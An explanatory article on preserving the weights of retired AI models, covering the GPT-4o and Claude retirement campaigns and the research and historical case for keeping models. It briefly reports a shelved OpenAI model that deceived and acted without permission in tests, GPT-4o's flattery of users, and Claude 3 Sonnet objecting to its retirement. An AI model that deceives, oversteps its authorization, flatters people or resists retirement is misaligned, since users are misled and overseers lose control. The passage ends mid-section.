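# Preserving the weights of withdrawn AI models, and the dispute over open or proprietary control

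## Model weights, hosted models and what it means to withdraw one

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial-intelligence (AI) model acquires in training and that, with the matching software, determine how it responds. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their most capable models on servers that they or approved partners run, and sell access to the models as an online service. Users have no copy, so they lose access when the developer and its partners stop running a model. The loss of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's older Claude models has led users, researchers and archivists to campaign for companies to handle withdrawals differently. Some ask the company only to keep the weights, some to keep the model usable, and some to publish the weights so that anyone can run them. Their opponents defend proprietary control, under which the developer alone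 decides who may run a model and for how long.

### How a hosted model answers a request

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic. Software splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In its simplest form a layer computes

y = f(Wx + b)

where x is the incoming list of numbers, W is a grid of weights, b is a further list of weights, and f is a fixed non-linear function, without which the whole stack would collapse into a single layer. Real models interleave this with an operation called attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, but attention too runs on learned grids of numbers. After the last layer comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next.

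Training sets the values in W and b. The developer starts with random numbers, runs the model on an enormous body of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developer stops and saves the numbers in one or more files, which anyone who has them can copy exactly.

Model weight files vary greatly in size. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) compiles fifteen notable releases from June and July 2026, ranging from a speech model with 0.56 billion parameters (the usual term for weights when counting them) to a model with 952 billion. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the smallest takes up about 1.1 gigabytes and the largest about 1.9 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary hard disk.

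A person who uses a hosted model never receives a copy of its weights. The user's text goes to a data centre, either from a chat window or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Servers there hold the weights in memory, compute a reply and send it back as text. A user who saves every conversation still has nothing that could produce a new reply. The host usually adds other components, such as standing instructions that precede the user's text and filters that block some requests, so the service depends on more than the weights.

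Withdrawing a hosted model is simple. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's API returns error 404, the code a web browser shows for a missing page, when someone requests a retired model. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate themselves, so a model can be retired on one platform while another still runs it.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

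A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer and its approved hosts. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a current example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists access through the company's products and API, but no download.

Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer published the training data and code. Most such downloads come from Hugging Face, a website that stores model files. Along with the weights, a usable release needs a description of how the layers fit together, the files used to turn text into tokens, and code that loads the model.

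"Open source" is a stricter term, though people often use it for any model they can download. The Open Source AI Definition also requires enough detail about the training data "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", as a commenter quotes it in the forum thread *Is anyone actually surprised by this?* Developers must describe even the data they cannot share. The distinction matters for preservation because the weights let a person run the existing model, while the data and code let a person try to build another like it. News coverage tends to blur this distinction. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* called a planned OpenAI model "open-source" but essentially described access to its weights.

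Fine-tuning and quantisation both recur in the dispute, and neither yields an exact copy of the original model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of a finished model. The ChatGPT of 2022, for instance, ran on a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-3.5. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but loses some fidelity. At four bits per weight instead of sixteen, the 952-billion-parameter model would need about 480 gigabytes.

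Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities or style. Because it doesn't require access to the weights, it is the only one of the three techniques that an outsider can attempt on a closed model without the developer's cooperation. But the result is a different model that resembles the first. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, a vale.rocks essay on vanished hosted models, likewise argues that rebuilding a closed model from scratch, as the research group EleutherAI attempted with GPT-Neo, produces a replica and not an archive of the original.

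### Four kinds of withdrawal

Retirement ends general access to a model, usually after a notice period called deprecation. Anthropic gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November, giving one day more than the 60 days' notice it promises for publicly released models. Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" while it still works, but OpenAI, as vale.rocks points out, uses the word for models that users can no longer reach.

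Suspension temporarily removes a model from service, by the company's choice or on a government's order. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users after the US Commerce Department reportedly barred it from distributing them to any foreign national (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic now lists both as active.

A developer can also shelve a model before release. On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relays the Journal's report that OpenAI did so because, in tests, the model deceived more than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After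 Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's milder explanation that the earlier version was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Customers lost nothing they had been using, but the weights existed, and a decision not to release a model doesn't settle what the developer does with its weights.

An unreleased and unnamed OpenAI model played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since "deactivated" the model, which means that OpenAI stopped running it, but not necessarily that it erased the files.

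A developer can remove a model from a download site, but not the copies people have already downloaded. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and took it down within hours because they had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media reported that several people who had already downloaded the model put copies back on GitHub and Hugging Face.

Removals can still cause trouble for people who rely on the official file. In the support thread *Model Consoles*, a user of the app store Olares Market complained that a developer had deleted one quantised version of its model Ornith 1.0 35B from Hugging Face. The store had to take that version down temporarily because it fetched the file from the developer's page and kept no substitute.

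### Retention, continued access and publication

An outsider cannot tell from any of these withdrawals alone what has happened to the weights. Apart from deletion, three arrangements are possible. Retention means the company keeps a copy but lets no one outside use it. Continued access means a retired model stays usable on the servers of its developer or an approved host. Publication means the developer releases the weights for download.

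Anthropic ordinarily keeps the weights of a retired Claude model without offering access to it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, but not to letting anyone use them. Requests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's API now fail, though the commitment still covers its weights.

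A company can keep a withdrawn model available without publishing its weights, as Anthropic has done with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic released the model in March 2024 and retired it on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to API users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic's glossary, however, defines a retired model as one "no longer available for use", so the label does not reliably indicate what the company is doing with a particular model. The Decoder describes Opus 3 as an exception to the usual complete shutdown, with no similar commitment for later models.

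Users still have access to Opus 3 only as a service. They can ask it new questions and record the replies, but they cannot examine its weights, fine-tune it on their own machines, or keep using it if Anthropic ends access.

WizardLM 2 is in almost the opposite position. Anyone who has the files can still run, inspect, alter and share the model, even though Microsoft withdrew it. But nobody is obliged to run it for others. Users without suitable hardware have to find a host that offers it, and if every host stopped doing so, most people would have no practical way to use the model, even though copies would survive.

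Continued access requires retention, because a server cannot run weights that nobody has kept, but a developer can retain weights without offering access to the model. Once copies of published weights have spread, the model remains available elsewhere even if the developer switches off its own service and erases its own files.

### Why the three demands differ

Storage is cheap. A disk or two would hold even a very large model, and Anthropic itself called its retention promise "small and low-cost". Running a model is more expensive, because its weights must be loaded into the fast memory of specialised chips before it can answer any requests. At two bytes per weight, the model with 952 billion parameters mentioned earlier would fill the memory of 24 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the capacity of Nvidia's widely used H100, regardless of how many people used it. Each additional model needs its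 own memory, which is one reason why the cost of access, in Anthropic's words, "scales roughly linearly" with the number of models served, and why a little-used old model is expensive per user.

Publishing the weights shifts that burden to users. The developer uploads the files once, and users pay for the machines to run the model, which a private person may not be able to afford. The commercial harm to the developer is harder to quantify. vale.rocks considers releasing the weights the best outcome for preservation, but concedes that companies have little incentive to do so and that an old model may still contain techniques useful to a competitor.

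Deleting a model's weights and publishing them are both irreversible. If no copy survives deletion, no later change of policy can bring the same model back, and retraining would produce a different one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the permanence of publication as his reason for caution when he postponed the company's open-weight model in July 2025: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". A company that keeps the weights without publishing them, whether or not it still offers access, can later open or close access to the model, publish the weights or, unless it is bound to keep them, delete them.

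The risks depend on who controls the machine that runs the model. If a company only retains the weights, its own staff are the only people who can use or misuse the model, unless the weights leak or are stolen. Continued access lets outsiders use the model, but the host remains in charge of safeguards, the measures against harmful use that a developer trains into the model or a host runs around it. The host can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, though it may find this harder with early models, many of which had weak protections. Once the weights are public, whoever runs the model decides whether to use any filters, and can try to weaken the trained-in safeguards through fine-tuning.

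The marginal risk of publishing a model's weights is the additional harm it makes possible, beyond what people could already do with existing models and other sources. This risk depends on what else is available at the time, so it can change over the years for the same weights. Proposals for delayed release, in which a developer would publish a closed model only after newer ones had replaced it, rely on that possibility.

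## The campaigns over GPT-4o and retired Claude models

The largest campaign for a withdrawn model concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024 as one model for text, images and sound. Users persuaded OpenAI to restore it in August 2025, but every later effort has failed. The campaigns over Claude models are much smaller. In both cases most signers want to keep using the model, and the demand for published weights has drawn far less support.

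### The first removal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The fullest account of what followed is 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report of 11 October 2026 on the continuing effort to save the model, which the news site IT之家 also carried. Many users joined a question-and-answer session that Sam Altman held on Reddit, where they complained that the new model was dumber and asked for the old one back. Altman soon agreed to let subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, keep using GPT-4o, and said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep older models. In a message that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Altman conceded that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for".

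Accounts differ on how quickly OpenAI reversed its withdrawal of GPT-4o. GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* puts the reversal at less than 24 hours, the campaigners at 48 hours, and Fortune (2026) at "days". Altman's promise and the model's reappearance in the menu were separate events, which may explain the different figures. Only paying users got GPT-4o back.

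In late September 2025, some users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model answered when a conversation turned emotional or sensitive. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the switching as a safety measure, and it continued, according to IT之家. Signers of the petition *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* want OpenAI to keep GPT-4o selectable and to stop passing their messages to GPT-5.

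#keep4o (2026), a self-described global coalition of users and developers, also collected assurances from OpenAI in a timeline attached to a press release. According to the timeline, Altman promised "plenty of advance notice" of any future removal and said on 29 October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". Taken literally, the second remark described OpenAI's intentions that day and didn't bind the company to anything, though the coalition treats it as a vow.

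### The notice of January 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini.

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because users no longer needed it as a stopgap. The company said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It had since used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which have settings for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI also said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users picked GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring older models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use. It did not mention the lawsuits over GPT-4o's alleged harms, which families had been filing since August 2025.

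Campaigners immediately disputed the 0.1% figure. The #keep4o campaign argued that OpenAI had divided by all of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, most of whom were on the free plan and couldn't select GPT-4o. If so, 0.1% still amounts to about 800,000 people a day. Signers of *Save GPT-4o*, a petition started on 1 February, added that ChatGPT had been switching people to versions of GPT-5 for months, so anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to change back manually.

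Neither objection shows that the number is false, and it is still decent evidence that GPT-4o had become a small part of OpenAI's traffic. But the objections make it poor evidence of how many subscribers wanted the model. OpenAI's notice doesn't give the share among people who could choose GPT-4o, which would be a better measure.

### What #keep4o and the petitioners asked for

When Altman appeared on a live podcast on 6 February, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not discuss the retirement directly, according to Fortune, but said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more".

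Four days later, #keep4o demanded that OpenAI immediately restore the older models in ChatGPT, release "text-only weights" for them, and publish a signed apology for what the coalition called false promises, secret rerouting and mockery of users by staff. Unless OpenAI complied by the end of 12 February, members would cancel their subscriptions together the next day. The coalition also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and the Senate banking committee to investigate.

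The words "text-only" limit the demand to the part of GPT-4o that people had been typing to. OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that ChatGPT's voice and image features run on "a similar base model" and would not change. Publishing the retired text model could therefore still have given competitors information about products on sale.

The #keep4o campaign based its demands on the claim that GPT-4o had helped people, above all disabled and neurodivergent users, and cited its own survey of 604 users as evidence. One critic, Terre, argued that GPT-4o's training had made it prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, according to VentureBeat. Terre saw the campaign itself as a symptom of this, since the model pleased people so well that they fought its retirement. The signatures can't be used to test that argument, because people would also campaign for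 a model that had really helped them.

The coalition's demands appear in separate petitions on Change.org. The largest, "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT", asks only for continued access, in ChatGPT and through the API. IT之家 dates it to April 2025, before the first removal. GovTech counted 21,900 signatures in mid-February 2026. The site's topic page, *4o*, listed 23,689 supporters on 22 May, and IT之家 gives 23,930 for 11 October. Fewer than 250 people signed in the four and a half months between the last two counts.

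Signers of *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o*, started on 2 February, also want access, but only for paying customers, through a "Classic Mode" with no end date.

Other campaigners called for publication of the weights from the start. Damore's petition *Open Source GPT-4o* (2025) asks for the weights under an open licence so that people can run the model on their own machines. She argues that GPT-4o served as assistive technology under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and gives instructions for filing discrimination complaints with the Justice Department. She started the petition on 23 August 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI restored the model, although IT之家 reports that campaigners first began calling for publication in early 2026. She has updated the text since, so some of its arguments may have been added later.

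Foster's *OpenAI: Preserve Legacy GPT Models* asks for the final weights of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and the tests OpenAI used to evaluate their safety. *Save GPT-4o* asks for publication, a promise not to delete the models, and affordable access in the meantime, with an interface for people who can't write code. It is the only one of the six petitions to ask for all three.

| Petition | What signers ask for | Signatures |
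|---|---|---|
| Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT | Access | 23,930 (11 October 2026) |
| Damore | Publication | 1,966 (12 May 2026) |
| *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o* | Access for paying users | 1,196 (20 June 2026) |
| *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model* | Access without rerouting | 513 (17 June 2026) |
| *Save GPT-4o* | Publication, retention and access | 463 (22 May 2026); 472 (11 October 2026) |
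| Foster | Publication of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 255 (16 May 2026) |

On the latest counts, petitions for access alone have nine to ten times as many signatures as petitions for publication of the weights. The comparison is rough because the dates differ, one person can sign several petitions, and the largest petition started earlier and received most of the press coverage. Citing all 24,000 signers of the main petition as supporters of open weights would be a mistake, because the petition doesn't call for open weights.

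The petitions for publication also differ on the licence. Foster suggests Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell a work. *Save GPT-4o* asks for a non-commercial research licence, under which a company could not ordinarily host the model for a fee. People who cannot afford the hardware would then depend on volunteers to host it, and many signers who want their old chat partner back would be no closer to getting it.

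### After 13 February

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the announced date and moved existing conversations to newer models. But Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, the assistants that customers build in ChatGPT.

Developers kept more access to GPT-4o than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots, which are fixed versions of a model that a program can request by name, and in January OpenAI said it was making "no changes at this time" to the API. However, an earlier decision to withdraw "chatgpt-4o-latest" still took effect. According to #keep4o, OpenAI had told developers in November 2025 that it would end access on 16 February. That name pointed to the version then running in ChatGPT, so a user who learned to use the API after the retirement could reach a version of GPT-4o, but not necessarily the one they remembered.

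OpenAI has since been withdrawing the remaining versions. It set 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for several GPT-4o models for audio and web search, according to an email reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*. The original snapshot, dated 13 May 2024, was due to follow on 23 October. That would leave the text snapshots of August and November 2024, which a developer listed in the same thread. In late October another developer complained publicly that OpenAI was going to shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027 without giving the required notice. If that date is right and covers both snapshots, the general public will then have no official way to use the text model.

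OpenAI's inconsistent use of the word "deprecated" makes these events harder to follow. On its help page for ChatGPT users, the word means that GPT-4o is gone, but on its page for developers it describes models that still work until their shutdown date.

The campaign continued but had no visible effect on OpenAI. Supporters posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, but these don't show how many people left. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards, several hundred paper cranes and printed testimonies from users.

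At the end of July the opensource4o coalition, led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation, asked OpenAI to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under Apache 2.0. The coalition argued that OpenAI's safety report of August 2024 had rated the model a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action. That report predates the March 2025 version by about seven months, so its ratings do not necessarily apply to it. If OpenAI had not yet decided whether to publish the weights, the coalition asked it to at least promise publicly not to delete them.

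On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archiving policy for all retired models, beginning with GPT-4o. He wants the finished weights under a suitable licence, and says he is not asking for the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools. He compares this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe, and points out that OpenAI would no longer have to serve the model. He also accuses the company of inconsistency for treating GPT-4o as outdated enough to retire yet valuable enough to lock up forever. Both judgements can be true, though, since a model can be too costly to serve and still contain trade secrets.

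IT之家 observes that the supporters have asked OpenAI for less over time: first to bring the model back, then to stop substituting another for it, then to publish it, and finally not to delete it. OpenAI could meet the last request with a one-sentence public statement and a little disk space. As of October, it had not replied to any request made since the retirement, so the model's return in August 2025 remains the campaign's only success.

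### The Claude campaigns

In July 2025, a few days before Anthropic was due to retire Claude 3 Sonnet, a user wrote to Kyle Fish, who leads the company's work on whether AI models have interests that deserve protection. The user reported that the model had repeatedly objected to its retirement, but said that this did not settle what the model was. The user asked Anthropic to keep it running for researchers, which this report classes as a request for continued access.

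The letter probably never reached Fish. The writer couldn't find a public address for him and guessed one, and the message bounced. Anthropic's automated support agent replied that the retirement was routine and recommended a newer version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the replacement. By the time the writer published the exchange, Anthropic had announced that it would retire that model too, about two months later. The letter achieved nothing, and Claude 3 Sonnet went offline on schedule.

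Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew a broader response in May 2026, when Anthropic removed it from the Claude app. According to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, it left the model menu on 15 May but was still available through the API. *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5* asks Anthropic to keep the model selectable in the app, as it did with Claude Opus 3, and available in the API for at least 24 months. It refers to several petitions with thousands of signatures in total, but doesn't give a count for each.

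Much of their case rests on a paper Anthropic had published six weeks earlier, in which its researchers identified 171 patterns of internal activity in Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as "calm" and "loving" and influence the model's behaviour. The petitioners argue that if this research matters, the model deserves preservation, and if it doesn't, Anthropic should explain why it published it. But the research can matter without Anthropic having to keep the model on sale.

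The petitioners make a stronger point about replication: outsiders cannot check or extend the results once the model is gone. But the renewed API access they propose would not solve that problem, because the researchers measured activity inside the model and the API returns only its replies. To repeat the measurements, an outside scientist would need the weights or special access to the model's internals on Anthropic's machines, and the petitioners ask for neither. Renewed API access would help people who study how the model behaves and people who want to talk to it.

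*Stop Killing Claude* has a wider aim and had only 47 signatures on 12 May 2026. Its signers want 90 days' notice before any model leaves the app, consultation with users, an ethical review of each retirement, and a full export of conversations beforehand. They also want "24-month minimum API retention". Here "retention" means continued access, so keeping a model in storage would not satisfy the demand. The petitioners argue that Anthropic has no business reason to remove a model people still want, because users pay for each token they process. But the fees from a few users may not cover the cost of keeping a model loaded.

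Sonnet 4.5 still had paying customers. According to billing data from Ramp, a corporate credit card company, reproduced in Willison (2026), the model accounted for 1.3 per cent of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic models in July, two months after it had left the app. That was nearly double the share of the more powerful Claude Opus 4.5.

Whether Anthropic gave fair warning depends on whether removing a model from the app counts as retiring it. *Stop Killing Claude* criticizes Anthropic for giving only six days' notice before the removal. Anthropic applied its promise of 60 days' notice only to the end of API access in November. The signers of *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5* want the promise to cover the app too, since most people without technical skills would have used the model there.

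The API version lasted about six and a half months after the model left the app, well short of the 24 months that both petitions request. Anthropic still has to keep the weights, but only because of a commitment it made in 2025, before either petition existed. Opus 3 is the only retired Claude model that remains available. Signers of *SAVE Claude Sonnet 4.5* attribute that exception to user feedback. Anthropic lists the effect on users who value a particular model as one drawback of retirement, along with lost research and possible risks to safety and to the models themselves, so public pressure was at most one of several reasons for keeping Opus 3 available.

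### An outside archive for retired models

All these campaigns either leave the weights with the developer or ask it to release them to everyone. Article 11, a project that has written a "constitution" for people and AI systems working together, proposes to store the weights itself. *The Lifecycle Question* (THE_BRIDGE and S2_CASE, 2026) offers "storage for old models. If the companies give them up". THE_BRIDGE is a person writing under a pseudonym, and S2_CASE is an instance of Claude Opus 4.7.

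Their draft, dated 25 April 2026, describes three levels of service. By default, the archive would store a model's weights and regularly check that the files had not changed. At the next level, it would keep them ready to load in about 30 seconds when someone with permission asked for the model. A few models would run continuously, which the draft acknowledges is too expensive to promise for every model. Even the middle level is demanding, because loading the 1.9-terabyte model described earlier would mean reading more than 60 gigabytes a second for 30 seconds, far beyond what a single disk can manage.

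The paper also suggests a "preservation licence", under which an archive could keep a model and consult it for non-commercial purposes but could not pass on the weights or sell access. This would be closer to retention than to publication, but an independent archive would keep the model instead of the developer. The arrangement would protect a model if its developer went bankrupt or changed its mind, and a company might accept it more readily than an open release. It would also create another place from which someone could steal the weights. For older models with weak safeguards, the paper proposes that every use be authorised and logged.

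They acknowledge that none of this can begin without a developer's consent: "Article 11 cannot save what no one will release." Their note describes an offer but names no company that has accepted it.

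## Why advocates want models preserved

Campaigners, researchers and philosophers give five main reasons for preserving withdrawn models: to repeat scientific experiments, to keep a historical record, to spare people the loss of a model they rely on, to protect any interests the model itself may have, and to make models less likely to resist replacement. These reasons don't all lead to the same demand. Scientists who want to rerun an experiment need access to the model, while people who worry about its interests may ask for little more than that the company store its weights.

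### Repeating experiments

Scientists check one another's results by repeating experiments, but outside researchers can't repeat an experiment on a closed model once the company that owns it switches it off. Advocates conclude that companies should keep models available for further tests if researchers have studied them.

A general claim about a model assumes that its name will still refer to the same system the next time someone tests it. That assumption often fails for closed models, because companies change them without renaming them and eventually retire them. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the "versioning problem" in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They cite tests by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.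 OpenAI has since retired both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody outside the company can test them again to find out what changed.

Retirement can also threaten a study that is still under way. For *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 students who had taken one programming course to describe small programs in plain English, and OpenAI's Codex model then tried to write the code. The study ran from March to July 2023. Partway through, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week. The remaining students would have had to use a different model, which would have spoiled any comparison with the earlier students. After public protest, OpenAI postponed the retirement until early 2024, and the researchers finished the study with Codex.

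They still advise colleagues to avoid proprietary models. Part of their own analysis already doesn't depend on OpenAI. They used StarCoder, an openly released model, for that part because running more than 2,000 student prompts through Codex 200 times each would have cost too much.

Many more papers face the same risk. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched the abstracts of biomedical papers and found 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 publications. In 41.6% of the mentions, the developer had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

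The true share is probably higher. Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o, with about 1,300 mentions, as having no retirement date, but OpenAI was withdrawing its remaining versions by the autumn. They also left out papers that name only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are even harder to repeat because readers can't tell which version the researchers used. Their own study used a dated version of GPT-4o to identify model names, so it too will eventually be hard to repeat.

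But these figures count papers at risk, not failed attempts to repeat them, and retirement may not be the main cause of failure. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to rerun 18 studies from two 2024 conferences, all of which used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Thirteen were too incomplete to run, and would have been even if every OpenAI model had stayed online. Of the other five, two seemed partly reproducible and three did not seem reproducible.

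Preservation has limits, but it is still useful. Researchers can ask a colleague for a missing script or rewrite it, but they can't recover a closed model either way. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested eight model variants, four of which went out of service a month later. An earlier version of the paper had called the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu inaccessible, but a second look suggested that they had more likely reasoned for so long that they exceeded a time limit. The researchers could not reproduce the original failure, partly because the models were gone, though they could check several other results against the raw outputs they had saved.

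Scientists could avoid much of this by choosing open-weight models. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend doing so wherever results must stay reproducible for a long time, and archiving the weights alongside the paper. That works when any capable model will do, but not for research on how ChatGPT affects the people who use it. Michaelov and colleagues accept that such research has to study the closed products themselves.

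The scientific argument supports continued access to a model when experiments need only its replies. Michaelov and colleagues think a company could ease the versioning problem by letting researchers select an exact version, keeping it available for a reasonable period and giving them reason to trust that it hasn't changed. They knew of no company that did all three. The argument supports publishing the weights, or at least allowing supervised access on the developer's machines, when experiments examine a model's internal activity, as Anthropic's did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers can't repeat either kind of experiment if the developer only stores the weights.

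### Keeping a record of influential models

Hundreds of millions of people have used products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Anyone who later wants to judge how these models influenced those users will need to answer new questions, and saved conversations won't contain the answers. Influential models should therefore remain open to inspection.

Vale, who wrote the vale.rocks essay on vanished models, fears that people are already losing "crucial historical context about AI development". Vale had found only one other notable discussion of the problem, a 2024 article by Johnson and Obradovich. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study to the model that produced its data, although the data and code survived.

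GPT-4o is an obvious candidate for a historical archive. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update because it made the model too flattering. A historian who wanted to know how readily that version endorsed bad ideas would have to run it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reports that OpenAI has never offered developers a fixed, dated copy of the later GPT-4o; the newest is from November 2024. So even while GPT-4o was still on sale, outsiders had no stable version of the model people used for much of 2025.

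Accountability raises a similar issue. *AI Debris* (2026) describes how an AI system can keep influencing decisions, behaviour and trust after its operator has switched it off. But its proposed remedy is a withdrawal report, which regulators would require for AI used in high-stakes decisions. If investigators can establish what went wrong from a good report and the relevant logs, they may not need the model.

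The weights are only one part of a hosted service, so they could even mislead investigators. Michaelov and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell which part of a closed system produced a given behaviour. For instance, an investigator who ran GPT-4o alone would not see the replies that people got when ChatGPT switched them to another model.

These are reasons for a company to keep the weights and also store the model's standing instructions, its filters and a record of when each was in use. A withdrawal report covers only the questions its writers thought of. If doctors suspected ten years from now that a retired model had given worse advice to patients of one sex, they would need to describe the same symptoms to it many times, changing only the patient's sex, and a report written at the time of withdrawal is unlikely to include that test.

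The historical argument therefore supports keeping the weights and giving courts, regulators and researchers a right to inspect them. Without that right, the company decides who may examine its past conduct. Publishing the weights would also serve this purpose, but neither publication nor continued access for the general public is necessary. A commenter on Vale's post doubted that any leading company would release its old models under an open licence and suggested a central charitable foundation to hold them, much like the archive that Article 11 has offered.

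### People who rely on a model

Some people come to depend on one model in their work or emotional lives, and its replacement may not meet the same needs. Campaigners argue that a company that encouraged this dependence should keep the model available.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, examines the first removal of GPT-4o. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts from X with the hashtag #keep4o, dated 6 to 14 August 2025, and two researchers coded every post by hand. About 13% of the posts expressed practical dependence on the model, such as that of a creative business that treated it as a partner. About 27% expressed a personal attachment, and 6% expressed both. One user, who had a companion called Rui in ChatGPT, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

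Some of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts. Lai found no comparable link between mentions of lost choice and the language of grief and friendship. Better notice, or keeping the old model in the menu for a while, might have satisfied some of these users.

Wu's preprint is a much larger study, covering 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify the posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 36.7% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 30.6% mentioned the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 28.2% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement.

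Wu also classified the 27,560 posts that made a demand by what people asked for. In 46.3% of them, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42.1% they wanted access to GPT-4o. Only 3.5% were requests for long-term preservation or for a way to use the model independently, such as open weights. Requests for access outnumbered these by about twelve to one, close to the ratio in the petitions.

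These percentages describe campaigners, not ChatGPT users in general, because both researchers looked only at people who used the campaign's hashtag. Lai's 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts. Wu has checked the classification of reasons on a sample of 200 posts, where five language models and one human coder agreed reasonably well, but has not yet checked the classification of demands. The share for preservation may also be slightly low, because Wu allowed each post at most two demands besides access. Still, errors of this kind would not easily close so wide a gap.

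Software depends on particular models too. Developers tailor their prompts to one model, and the same prompts can work much less well on another. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, also found silent failures, in which a program caught the error caused by a retired model and presented it as the model's output, so a user might not notice that the model was gone.

But dependence may be a reason to end access if a model wins people's loyalty through harmful flattery, as Terre said GPT-4o did. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each on GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and a language model scored the 2,100 replies on ten-point scales.

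| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
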